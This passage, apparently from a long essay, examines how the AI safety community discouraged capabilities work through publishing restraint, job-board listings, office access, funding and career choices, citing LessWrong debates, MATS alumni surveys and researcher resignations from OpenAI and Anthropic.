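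The LessWrong post attracted 61 comments, and most commenters disagreed with its conclusion. A reply by Leo Gao received 61 points, plus 47 in a separate vote on agreement. Gao sympathised with being careful but thought Leake had underestimated how hard it is to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot and then convince anyone that it works. Gao also thought that fear of saying the wrong thing was already harming discussion of alignment, and that it did even more harm when it made people afraid to think. Another commenter rejected the conclusion but upvoted the post, saying that the attitude behind it was widespread and that people should argue about it openly.

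Habryka defended part of Leake's case in a reply that received 34 points. He thought research that makes current AI more helpful to its developers mostly helps them build dangerous systems faster, and that people were wrong to equate it with alignment.

The thread also contained some direct pressure. When one critic of Leake mentioned having written a couple of posts about the basics of deep learning, another user replied that these did more harm than good and that the critic should discuss such things only in private messages. Otherwise the critic might be the person who "burns the last two days before the world is destroyed". A similar comment suggested that Neel Nanda, as an employee of a company "trying to destroy the world", should consider publishing nothing else useful. The critic asked where this would end, and whether people should also stop publishing research on generating music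 or on how primates see, or whether Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about computers.

Leake later gave a milder account of the post's purpose. Many people publish by default, and Leake wanted them to weigh the consequences first.

### MIRI's secrecy and its critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already adopted a stricter version of this policy in 2018, when it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

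*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a LessWrong post of October 2023, quotes an unnamed former insider who thought MIRI had been "overly cautious with infosec". According to the insider, people there believed that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They thought that if MIRI discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through them to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's progress. The insider did not think MIRI had enough evidence for this and wished MIRI had shared more.

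The post used MIRI as an example of a wider problem. It argued that alignment researchers had become so afraid of speeding up AI that they avoided promising subjects and withheld results from the people building the most advanced systems. Understanding how to align a general intelligence will involve understanding how to build one, so someone who avoids every idea with implications for capabilities may also avoid the ideas that would work. Fear could also distort researchers' judgment, because people readily believe a vague chain of events leading from their paper to disaster but doubt an equally vague one leading to safety.

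Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, disliked the post's mocking tone but agreed with some of its points. He could not judge whether MIRI was too cautious without knowing its secrets, and he questioned whether everything it withheld was alignment research. He favoured deciding case by case. For example, a researcher who has an idea that anyone building AGI would eventually have to discover can think about it privately until somebody else publishes it, and then discuss any alignment work that depends on it. Byrnes often did this himself, but he found these decisions stressful and never knew whether he had made the right ones.

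Other commenters thought secrecy had reduced MIRI's influence. One said MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety, despite having started early, and blamed this partly on how little it had published in the field since the mid-2010s. Another thought secrecy had been a reasonable bet while MIRI was optimistic about its research, and noted that it had recently been publishing much more.

The post's critique depends partly on its author's optimistic view that alignment would not be very hard and that OpenAI had the most promising approach. Someone with that view would see little harm in sharing ideas with OpenAI, whereas Leake believed that OpenAI was heading cheerfully towards doom.

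### Whether silence on a forum can slow a large company

One of Leake's critics made a rough estimate, assuming that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one and that both groups are equally talented. On those assumptions, even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities research would grow by only 10 per cent, and their published safety work presumably helps the companies less than that. But if the ban on publishing halved the speed of safety research, it would slow safety far more than it slowed the companies.

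If silence slows alignment research by a fraction *d* and capabilities research by a fraction *k*, the amount of alignment research that people finish before AGI arrives is multiplied by

(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *k*)

Silence therefore helps only if *k* is larger than *d*. If *d* is 0.5 and *k* is as high as 0.1, researchers finish only about 56 per cent as much as they would without it.

This assumes that a typical piece of safety research contributes no more to capabilities than a typical piece of capabilities research. Someone offered RLHF as a counterexample, because of what it had done for OpenAI's products. A few results like that could make *k* larger than *d*, though the critic doubted that RLHF was a good example. Ordinary forum posts probably contribute much less to capabilities than the average research paper. Gao pointed out that AI researchers see too many ideas to try them all, so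 they learn to ignore those that lack strong experimental evidence or the support of a respected colleague.

People who call for silence can point to few clear cases. In the comments on Soares's *Request*, someone asked for an example of one major AI advance that relied heavily on interpretability research. The answer was Hyena Hierarchy, a design that might let models handle much longer texts, because the paper describing it cites several interpretability studies. Those citations show that capabilities researchers read this work, but not that they needed it. Anthropic produced some of the cited research and publishes its own papers, so stricter rules on LessWrong would not have kept that research from anyone.

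The case for holding back is stronger when an author has already tested an idea, because this saves companies from having to test it themselves. One commenter who disagreed with Leake still thought people should reconsider publishing a trick for more efficient training if their experiments had shown that it worked. Few people would find such a trick by accident while doing safety research, and anyone who deliberately set out to test one should notice that they were doing capabilities work.

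### Who pays for the silence

Researchers at a large company can keep an idea off the internet and still discuss it with many well-informed colleagues. Independent researchers often have only the forum, and need published work to get a job or a grant. One of Leake's readers asked how newcomers were supposed to establish themselves if they could not publish.

Newcomers may also be the worst judges of what is dangerous. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* called for caution about publishing, but its author later added a note partly retracting this. The author had been too new to the field to tell which research was risky, and had been so determined never to advance capabilities "in even the slightest or most indirect form" that it held back their own progress. They still opposed publishing research that blatantly advanced capabilities. This is one person's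 experience, but the warnings probably do the most harm to newcomers who take them seriously and do not know enough to discount them.

A private forum might let people share ideas without making them public. Leake's readers suggested posts that only trusted members could open, with a record of who had read what, and an encrypted copy of the Alignment Forum. Others objected that a member could leak a post by taking a screenshot, and that a group large enough to compete with the companies would be large enough to attract spies. Dividing the group tightly enough to keep spies out might leave it without enough lively discussion to solve anything.

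### Warnings that attract attention

Leake objected to labelling an idea as dangerous because readers learn from the label that the idea is powerful. The same objection would apply to the disclaimer suggested to the hobbyist in 2023. In a comment on another post, Leake tentatively extended the objection to public warnings about AI in general, reasoning that some people who hear that AI is powerful will be frightened but others will want to build it, and that one sufficiently capable group is enough to kill everyone.

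There may have been a small example in 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included safety tests by the group ARC Evals, and one of Soares's commenters said the report may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals with little supervision. The commenter guessed that this sped things up by a few weeks at most, since other people were building similar tools, and thought the tests had done much more good than harm.

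Deleting a post can also draw attention to it. In 2010 Yudkowsky removed a LessWrong post about Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that would punish people who had not helped to create it. He was worried about harm to readers rather than about capabilities, but the deletion helped to make the idea one of the most famous posted on the site. If a moderator deleted a capabilities post today, the deletion would appear in a public log, where anyone looking for powerful ideas could find it.

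The same problem makes the argument for silence hard to check. One supporter of Leake claimed to know of posts that people should never have published, but would not name them because that would draw attention to them. A sceptic replied that a few clear examples would be worth the risk because they would probably persuade many authors to hold back. The sceptic suggested that if the examples were too dangerous to share, a trusted third party could examine them and report only whether the claim was true.

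## Job boards, events, funding and standing in the community

An AI company can ignore online criticism, but organisations that advertise jobs, host events or give out grants can also withhold their help. This can affect even people who don't care what the community thinks of them, as long as they want something it offers. The organisations also don't have to accuse anyone. Funders reject most applicants anyway, so a funder who turns down a project because it might advance capabilities need not say so, and outsiders rarely hear about it. The known cases are mostly ones that somebody argued about in public.

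### The 80,000 Hours job board

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its job board. 80,000 Hours described the board's vacancies as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems" and listed these under AI safety. Yet one was IT support for OpenAI's Macs and audio-visual equipment, and another was for a product manager at Anthropic. Ellen guessed that more than half of the board's readers knew little about either company's record. Readers could click straight through to an application, so Ellen wanted a warning beside each listing as well as in a separate article.

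Staff removed the full-stack engineering job at OpenAI, but listings for prompt engineers, IT support and product research stayed up. Ellen made the complaint public in early 2024 and later wrote that staff responded by removing one more listing. Benjamin Hilton defended listing some jobs outside safety. In his career review, he had praised the companies as high-performing places to learn, with excellent reputations and useful connections. Another commenter asked whether a recommendation from a charity known for doing good also improved the companies' reputations, and whether that was acceptable.

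By the middle of 2024 critics had better evidence against OpenAI. A LessWrong user called Raemon asked 80,000 Hours and similar services to stop listing its jobs altogether, for four main reasons:

- OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It provided nowhere near that much, and disbanded the team when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left.
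- It had made wide use of secret non-disparagement agreements.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, said that Altman had misled the board, which learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.
- Several former employees did not think OpenAI's safety culture was on course to handle AGI.

Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need to understand the company's politics well and keep their own judgement under pressure. A job board, Raemon argued, cannot select for such people. Raemon wanted the community to keep talking to OpenAI and perhaps trade with it, but not to give it free recruits. The case against listing Anthropic seemed less clear to Raemon.

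Raemon also considered how OpenAI could return to good standing. In Raemon's view, an apology from Altman would count for little, but it would help a lot if he left or if senior staff admitted what had gone wrong and held Altman to account. It was hard to identify a step OpenAI would take only if it had really changed, because it could set up a new safety team or sign new commitments just to look good.

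The manager of the job board replied that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. But the manager said the board was meant to help people find jobs where they could work on important problems or gain useful skills, sometimes at organisations whose missions the manager disagreed with, and not to endorse employers. Since the news about OpenAI a month earlier, the only OpenAI jobs the board had listed were in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. Listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also carried a note linking to the career review.

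### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Several readers said that the manager's intentions did not determine how people would interpret a listing. One compared the OpenAI jobs to an environmental manager's job at BP. The work might be good in itself, but it could also help BP sell more oil by making the company cleaner and more respectable. A defender of the job board answered that the right person in the right job can do a great deal of good even at an organisation that does a great deal of harm. On this view, 80,000 Hours should list a job if it might be one of the best opportunities for somebody, even if most readers should not take it.

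The sharpest objection was to the listing rather than the job. OpenAI is so famous that anyone who learns of its vacancies only through 80,000 Hours probably won't contribute much to safety. The listing might persuade someone who already knows about OpenAI and is hesitating, but mainly because it seems to carry 80,000 Hours' approval, which the manager said it did not. However, a listing could still help a good candidate who has heard of OpenAI but doesn't know which of its teams do serious safety work.

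The 80,000 Hours job board can support the norm only if its staff can tell safety jobs from capabilities jobs. The board's manager judged vacancies partly by their teams. The board listed jobs on two OpenAI teams, Alignment Science, which studied how to make AI follow human intentions once people can no longer supervise it directly, and Preparedness, which tracked catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Safety Systems team was a harder case because its work might blend into product development. The manager did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of these teams to be straightforward lies, and said that if a team's research didn't match its description, that would be a reason to stop listing its jobs. Raemon thought this was too trusting, and considered one Alignment Science vacancy 60 per cent likely to be a capabilities job that was alignment work in name only. OpenAI had a broad idea of alignment, and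 its staff might sincerely use the word for work that mostly improved its products.

Readers also disagreed about the remedy. Habryka did not want 80,000 Hours to leave out jobs just because listing them made it look bad. He thought it should recommend whatever it believed was best and be willing to say that working somewhere might be miserable or harmful. He compared it to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it cannot give bad ratings, and recalled that many people had trusted the community's good opinion of Bankman-Fried. Another participant preferred a more courteous warning, because blunt public criticism can escalate a small quarrel.

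This participant also thought many casual readers would see a listing as an endorsement regardless of the note's wording, but offered to reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10 per cent did. 80,000 Hours would have learned more from such a survey than from another round of comments.

### The threat of a boycott

An organiser who recruits people into AI safety wrote on LessWrong that they were considering a boycott of 80,000 Hours until it put warning labels on its job board. They would stop linking to 80,000 Hours, tell people not to trust its advice, and ask other organisers to do the same. A boycott could have mattered more to 80,000 Hours than hostile comments, because local organisers send it many of its readers. The organiser at first claimed that OpenAI's whole safety team had quit, and later corrected this but stood by the demand for labels.

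One reader worried that the threat might push 80,000 Hours into defending its reputation instead of thinking about the question, but also thought the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI. Someone else replied that if 80,000 Hours had done something that deserved a boycott, people should say so, however awkward it was to answer. On the EA Forum, a defender of the listings asked critics to argue about whether the jobs were good rather than apply political pressure.

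The manager reworded the notes and promised to think about how to avoid implying endorsement, but kept OpenAI on the job board. The 80,000 Hours career review still favours safety and security jobs at the companies over most others.

OpenAI hardly needs a charity's job board to fill its product jobs, so losing those listings probably did it little harm. The change may have influenced readers more. Someone who sees only safety and security jobs at OpenAI may infer that 80,000 Hours disapproves of the rest, which is one way people learn what others expect of them.

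### Lightcone closes its offices

Lightcone had already withdrawn a much more expensive kind of help, a shared office in Berkeley that it had opened in August 2021 for rationalists, effective altruists and people working on catastrophic risks. About 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests. Rent, food and contractors came to about $110,000 a month. In January 2023 Lightcone told users that the office would close in March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) includes the messages in which Habryka and Pace explained why.

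Habryka had supported the office because he assumed that the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems and that helping it grow was therefore good. He no longer believed this strongly enough to justify the cost. When someone asked how an office could do harm, his examples included Anthropic. As he understood its plan, the company would do a lot of capabilities research to gain influence, then rely on being more careful than its rivals when AI became dangerous. In his view, the plan depended entirely on whether people could trust Anthropic's leaders, and he thought he was only slightly better at judging their character than he had been at judging the leaders of FTX. Without that trust, he thought, the community was just adding another competitor to an arms race. He also thought that the community's ideas and people had played a substantial part in founding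 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better without them.

Worry about Anthropic was only one of many reasons. FTX had collapsed two months earlier, and Habryka saw the fraud as a symptom of a wider tolerance for deception. He also thought RLHF had drawn a lot of investment into AI. Pace complained that newcomers wanted well-paid jobs among pleasant people, and that writing on the EA Forum had become more about showing loyalty than explaining the world. He also had practical reasons. Lightcone was about to have two sites, offices were hard to experiment with, and their users had started few new projects together.

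Pace's account of whom Lightcone let into its office suggests that the team had not used access to penalise capabilities work. It invited people whose work on catastrophic risk it respected, and people and organisations in good standing with effective altruists, for example because they had a major grant or their research was widely read. It kept out people whom many others would find repellent or frightening, and people it thought had broken important norms. Pace gave the norms against lying and sexual assault as examples. Over the previous year he had chosen mainly by good standing, and he had come to doubt that it was a reliable guide to a person's ethics or research.

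Closing the office was therefore a blunt response to the worry about Anthropic. The people who lost desks included staff at the safety research organisation FAR and at AI Impacts, while Anthropic lost at most a place to meet recruits. A funder or host that distrusts a whole community can avoid helping the parts it dislikes by helping nobody, but this also hurts the people it most wants to support.

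### Conferences and the price of a room

Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, which looks like a more luxurious version of the old office. When a reader asked what had changed, a team member explained that Lighthaven charges for most of what it offers, so its users have less reason to flatter the hosts. It also has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff, whereas more than 100 people had roughly permanent access to the old office. Lightcone can choose the residents carefully and rent the rest of the campus to a wider range of people.

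*The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* offers lower rates to projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world, and estimates the usual price at $100 to $250 per person per day. It does not bar AI companies. There is also no known rule against their staff attending EA Global, the main series of effective altruist conferences. Raemon wanted the conference's organisers to exclude OpenAI from its job fair, which would have penalised the company as a recruiter but still let its employees attend.

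In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event at which Altman spoke, and that Habryka would let AI companies use the campus to recruit capabilities researchers, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends had donated because they saw the campus as a way to protect humanity, and regretted donating when they heard this.

Habryka said that the post contained many errors but that this claim was technically true. He said he might charge three or four times the usual cost of such an event, or more, and use the money to pay for Lightcone's other work. He argued that at a high enough price the companies would lose more than they gained, so even someone opposed to helping them should accept the deal.

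The problem with this argument is that a company that agrees to pay presumably expects the event to be worth more than it costs. If 100 people attend for two days at $250 per person per day, the normal price is $50,000 and the quadrupled price is $200,000. Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers about $550,000 a year, so a company that found even one good recruit might consider the event cheap. A price higher than the benefit would keep the company away. The better defence of the surcharge is that the good Lightcone could do with $200,000 would outweigh the harm done by the recruits. A donor can reasonably accept that, but it relies on Lightcone using the money well, not on the surcharge penalising the company.

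The policy also seems at odds with Habryka's view that capabilities researchers should not normally be members of the community in good standing. He may see no conflict, since a hotel owner can rent rooms to people he wouldn't accept socially, but Samin's friends had thought they were paying for something more selective than a hotel.

### Whether funders penalise capabilities work

Funders could refuse to support anyone who advances capabilities, or anyone who has recently left a safety organisation to do so. The largest funder did the opposite early on, with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Smaller funders have not adopted a firm rule either.

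Manifund, a charity that runs a website for grants, gives selected people, called regrantors, budgets of at least $100,000 each to spend on AI safety projects of their choice. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* named the first ten for that year, including Tamay Besiroglu of the start-up Mechanize. One campaigner had called him a traitor because of the start-up, but Manifund chose him knowing his role there, since its announcement listed the company beside his name. Manifund looked for regrantors with good taste in people and projects, time to spend on the job, and contacts that other funders lacked. It also wanted them spread across competing organisations, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its criteria did not include how a person's day job affected AI capabilities.

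Mechanize caused more trouble for Manifund in 2026, when Abramovitch and Austin listed an early investment in the company alongside Abramovitch's AI safety grants. In the LessWrong discussion, Abramovitch argued that all of Mechanize's revenue came from AI companies, so anyone who accepted investing in those companies should also accept investing in Mechanize. That argument is consistent, but the commenter he was answering could just as consistently reject both investments, having turned down chances to invest in AI companies and donate the profits. The commenter added that reasonable people disagreed.

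They also disagreed about what Abramovitch had done. The announcement claimed that he had "nudged" Ege Erdil into starting Mechanize. Abramovitch denied this, saying Erdil was already doing it. Austin Chen checked with him and offered the correction that Abramovitch had mainly persuaded the founders not to set Mechanize up as a non-profit. If so, the argument that another investor would have supplied the same money covers only part of his contribution, since another investor might have given different advice or given it too late to matter.

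People in these discussions objected to counting Mechanize as a credit in AI safety, but nobody proposed taking away Abramovitch's role or Besiroglu's budget. A person can apparently keep a position of trust in the community while helping a company that many members consider dangerous. Lightcone, Manifund and 80,000 Hours also make their own judgements without coordinating, so someone who loses favour with one can often turn to another.

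### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Refusing to fund people works only if they need the money, and by 2026 much of the wealth belonged to people at AI labs such as Anthropic. The company had long matched its employees' donations of shares with shares of its own. Chen, who posts on the EA Forum as akrolsmir, recalled in *akrolsmir's Shortform* that it had once given three shares for every one an employee donated. He later found that its careers page offered only a one-for-one match, up to a quarter of the employee's equity grant.

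Under the later terms, an employee with a grant worth $1 million could donate $250,000, and charities would receive $500,000. With a three-to-one match, charities would have received $1 million from the same donation. Chen was designing a similar scheme for Manifund, so he asked whether anyone knew why the terms had changed.

Even with less generous matching, the sums could be very large. One guide on the EA Forum told charities that more than $37 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI could be "in play" in a single year. That figure is a guess at what people might give, and much of the money may go to other causes or never be donated. But even a tenth of it would be close to the roughly $4 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna had given to all causes by late 2025. The guide advised charities to make their quality easy to see, so that the evaluators and donors whom AI company staff already trusted would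 recommend them.

Manifund also planned for this money. In *Regranting in 2026*, it expected much of the money to reach AI safety soon and thought there were too few good projects to spend it on. Many of its best regrantors had worked at AI companies. They had good judgement but could not yet sell their shares. Manifund now asked them to fund part of their own budgets. If they agree, people who build frontier models will have a larger say in which safety research goes ahead. Some of them know the research well and may choose better than an outsider would, but they are also less likely than most donors to object to people working for their employer.

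According to an EA Forum user, effective altruists decided that AI safety was a priority, so some of them joined AI companies. They became rich as the companies became valuable, then gave to effective altruist organisations, including some that evaluate or oversee the same companies. Each step can be innocent, and an employee may even prefer to fund critics of Anthropic. But an organisation that relies on a few hundred donors from one company has a reason to avoid annoying them, even if none of them asks it to.

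### Whether the ties mute criticism

The largest funder had close ties to Anthropic before this money arrived. Karnofsky, its former head, had joined his wife at the company, and 80,000 Hours has disclosed the family tie to its readers. Carlsmith also moved from the funder to Anthropic. He showed his post about the move to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

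*Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety* suggests that these ties, and Open Philanthropy's funding of most of the field, push people towards research and away from campaigning against the companies, though it presents the point about Open Philanthropy as only a suspicion. It also suggests, more simply, that many people in AI safety stay silent because they quietly hope to work at Anthropic or one of its rivals and will not denounce a future employer. The explanation about jobs is more plausible because it requires no pressure from anyone, since ambitious young people can see for themselves that the companies have the biggest safety teams.

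Both explanations are hard to test. Habryka, Samin and Raemon have criticised the companies harshly and at length, so the ties do not silence everyone. But people who choose to keep quiet leave no record, and those who speak may have the least to lose. A better test would compare what people say about Anthropic before and after they receive money from its employees or apply for a job there.

Critics outside the movement are less tentative. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its IPO would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Torres regards the movement as a dangerous cult and so objects to it receiving more money from any source. People inside the movement who worry about its independence object more narrowly to money from the AI industry, and would welcome billions for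 AI safety from almost any other industry.

### Williams's charge

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026), Williams argued that effective altruists were too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should take the lead instead. In the disputes over job boards and offices, community members had asked whether to withdraw their support from AI companies, whereas Williams was asking the public to stop relying on the community's members.

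A good deal of evidence supports the charge of closeness. Besides the donors, the marriage and the moves between employers, there is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. The trust's members have included Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global. If the event's organisers ever considered banning Anthropic from recruiting there, their chief executive would have had a role on both sides of the decision.

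It is harder to show that these ties prevent the movement from stopping AI. Many effective altruists do not want to stop it. In Denkenberger's small poll of EA Forum users, fewer than half wanted either a pause now or a permanent ban on AGI. The rest may have been influenced by friends at the companies, but they may also have found the arguments for a pause unconvincing or expected a pause to fail. Ties also do not always produce loyalty. While working at Anthropic, Carlsmith published a long argument for restraining AI development, and hundreds of the company's employees asked governments to make a slowdown possible.

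Openness to handing the future to AI is a matter of belief, so cutting financial ties would not end it. Some people think advanced AIs could deserve moral consideration. Others go further and think AIs might be worthy successors to humanity, a view its critics call successionism. Someone can want to treat AIs decently and still be horrified by the idea of humans giving way to them. Many people in these disputes joined the movement because they wanted to stop AI from taking control.

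Effective altruists were already trying to answer their critics when Williams wrote. Ten days earlier, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the movement faced accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism, and that Dario Amodei, a key figure in its early days, now denied any link with it. The charge that effective altruists exaggerate the danger of AI is nearly the opposite of Williams's charge that they are too friendly with the people causing it. If the movement distanced itself from Anthropic to satisfy Williams, it would probably look more alarmist to its other critics.

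In an earlier exchange on the EA Forum, a critic complained that effective altruists in AI safety always found a reason to support Anthropic, and that young members were afraid to seem unsophisticated by disagreeing. Another user partly agreed, and was often annoyed that effective altruists preferred the status, pay and comfort of frontier companies to projects that might do more good. But this user had also found effective altruists far more likely than other people to take on scrappy, unglamorous work. Humanists who want to lead the opposition to AI will need people willing to do that work, and a way to pay them that does not depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

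## Did the norm change what people did with their careers?

A norm against capabilities work can slow AI down only if it changes what someone does. An engineer who knows about the norm and turns down a job at OpenAI may have another reason, such as a better offer elsewhere. The norm changed that engineer's career only if they would have taken the job without it.

### Four possible effects

Nobody can observe the career a person would have had without the norm. The norm explains why someone refused a job advancing AI capabilities only if they would have accepted it had they believed that others were taking such jobs and that nobody expected them to refuse. Someone who would have refused whatever anyone else did was acting on a conviction.

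The difference could take four forms:

- **Never applying.** A student or programmer rules out capabilities jobs and does something else. This withholds the most work from the companies, but hardly anyone announces an application they did not make.
- **Choosing a safety role over a capabilities role.** Someone works on alignment, at a frontier company or elsewhere, when they could have been training more powerful models. Employment records show the job they took but not the ones they could have had.
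- **Leaving earlier.** An employee resigns in their third year instead of their fifth. Some departures are public, and people often give reasons.
- **Only explaining oneself.** The employee stays, does the same work and writes a justification for it. The company loses nothing except the time it took to write.

### Where people trained in AI safety end up

The MATS programme gives newcomers a mentor and a stipend for a few months of alignment research. Its alumni have skills that frontier companies want, and they have probably heard most of the arguments against capabilities work. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and another 29 per cent did alignment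 research independently. One person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities.

Two more alumni who put themselves in the capabilities category answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them raises the share to three in 74, or about 4 per cent. One of the three was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which few people would call capabilities work. The other two were doing pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work. Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, is clearly capabilities work.

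Alumni who have gone into capabilities work may also be less willing to answer a survey from an alignment programme. About 85 alumni did not reply in time. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would still be low, at about 6 per cent.

To cover more people, an EA Forum user looked up 647 participants in nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS. The user estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of the 30 may have worked in policy or security, so the share doing capabilities work was probably smaller. The user made the estimate quickly, relying on AI tools and their own judgement of who worked on safety. Several of the fellowships also train people for policy or journalism, and those people were unlikely to be offered jobs building models anyway.

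Most of the scholars in the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, who had stayed on for extra months of research, wanted to join a frontier company. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded, and the scholars were absent from these companies mainly because they had not managed to get in. By December 2024, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, 22 per cent were doing a PhD and 17 per cent had not found employment. The percentages suggest a group of only about 18 people. The wider rule against working at these companies in any role evidently had little influence on them. They may well have respected the narrow rule against capabilities work, since they had trained in alignment and probably wanted safety jobs.

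Later figures have similar limits. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort. It warns that the most engaged alumni are the most likely to reply, and two of the recent cohorts had 15 and 18 respondents. It also counts non-profits and companies together, so its figures do not show how alumni chose between them, which is the choice people argue about.

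None of these figures measures the effect of the norm alone. MATS selects people who want to do alignment research, and most of them presumably wanted to before they applied. If 4 per cent of its alumni work on capabilities, the share without the norm might have been 20 per cent, or it might have been the same 4 per cent. Comparing the alumni with other machine learning graduates would not settle this, because the two groups also differ in what they believe about AI, how much they care about money and which employers want them. A reader of the 647 profiles raised the same problem about the fellowships themselves, which might on balance be moving people towards the companies or away from them.

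A better study would survey people who had offers for both a safety job and a capabilities job. Researchers could ask how much each job paid, what they thought of the risk, and which they would have chosen if nobody they knew had minded either way. This would address the norm's effect directly, though the answers might be inaccurate, since few people like to think they chose a career to please their friends.

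### People deciding where to apply

One of the few first-hand accounts of someone trying to follow the norm comes from the comments on Soares's 2023 request that people stop pushing the frontier. A job seeker asked how far the request extended and said that safety jobs were especially scarce outside the United States. They did not expect to become an independent researcher or start an organisation, and would "definitely need to find a job". Their fallback plan was to join an AI company, learn there, and either contribute to its safety work or move into safety later as a more experienced engineer.

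The rule had already affected how this person thought about the options, and it might have led them to turn some down, depending on what else was available. A MATS alumnus described the same dilemma after years of applying for any safety position that fitted their circumstances. They had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful. Obeying the rule is much harder for people in this position than for someone who can choose between two good offers.

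One reply to the job seeker proposed that alignment organisations hire as many people as they could, even beyond their immediate needs, to keep them out of capabilities research. Based on actual conversations, another commenter expected this to backfire because some people would head towards capabilities to get paid to stay out. Someone also pointed out that students cannot quite take a degree in technical alignment, and that the most closely related degrees and jobs make the problem worse. A newcomer who follows the rule strictly may therefore struggle to learn enough to do the alignment work the rule is supposed to protect.

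Other people seem to have influenced some careers by making safety work attractive. One MATS alumnus expected that belonging to the community would make them more likely to "aim big life decisions towards AI safety". Another had found independent research gruelling and lonely, and said they would probably be less committed to the career without the sense of "a competent and caring community". Both say outright that other people affected their plans, which nobody does in the public resignation statements. But they describe being encouraged to do safety work, and don't mention anyone disapproving of the alternative. A third respondent, who was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, gave several motives, including useful alignment research, experience at a frontier company, career capital and savings.

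People who turn down capabilities jobs rarely publish their reasons. One public refusal involved unpaid advice rather than a job. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about why leading AI researchers are deserting their companies, reports that Anthropic had been inviting religious thinkers to confidential meetings about the moral character of its models. Luke Burgis, a Catholic author, declined because he suspected the company wanted him to lend moral credibility to decisions it had already made, and because he would not be able to speak freely. Like many rationalists, Burgis worried about complicity, but he gave no sign that their norm influenced him. It may not influence an engineer who refuses a job for similar reasons either.

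### The reasons people gave for leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast progress in AI and left in April 2024, having lost hope that the company would act responsibly. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to the New York Post (2024). He had tried to change the company from inside, but later told an interviewer that its leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed and then doing nothing. He had been willing to give up his shares over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, but in the end he kept them.

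Many of his colleagues left at around the same time. Fortune (2024) reported that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of AGI, only about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that it was "people sort of individually giving up". Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on superintelligence, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Even without coordination, one resignation can influence others, because it removes a colleague who made it easier to stay. But the narrow rule exempts most of the people who left, and their departures reduced the number of safety researchers at OpenAI without reducing the number of capabilities researchers.

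Jacob Coxon is a better test, because he did the work that the norm forbids. He spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, in an announcement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to reach superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on its own.

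Coxon's account of his decision is mostly about what he learned at work. At first the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. Later he looked at what the next models might be able to do and thought he might be afraid of them. He worried that a coming generation would have research ideas as good as his own and need little supervision. A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the following year finally persuaded him. He had assumed that society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close, but found that some people at the company no longer expected regulation or international agreement in time.

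Criticism from the AI safety community does not seem to have been enough to make him quit. He had three years to respond to it, but he went from one frontier company to another four months before he quit. The community may still have influenced him through its arguments. His announcement rejects the excuse that "it's happening anyway", which is the replaceability argument, and many of his other points had circulated on LessWrong for years. But he could also have encountered them in newspapers or in conversation with Anthropic staff.

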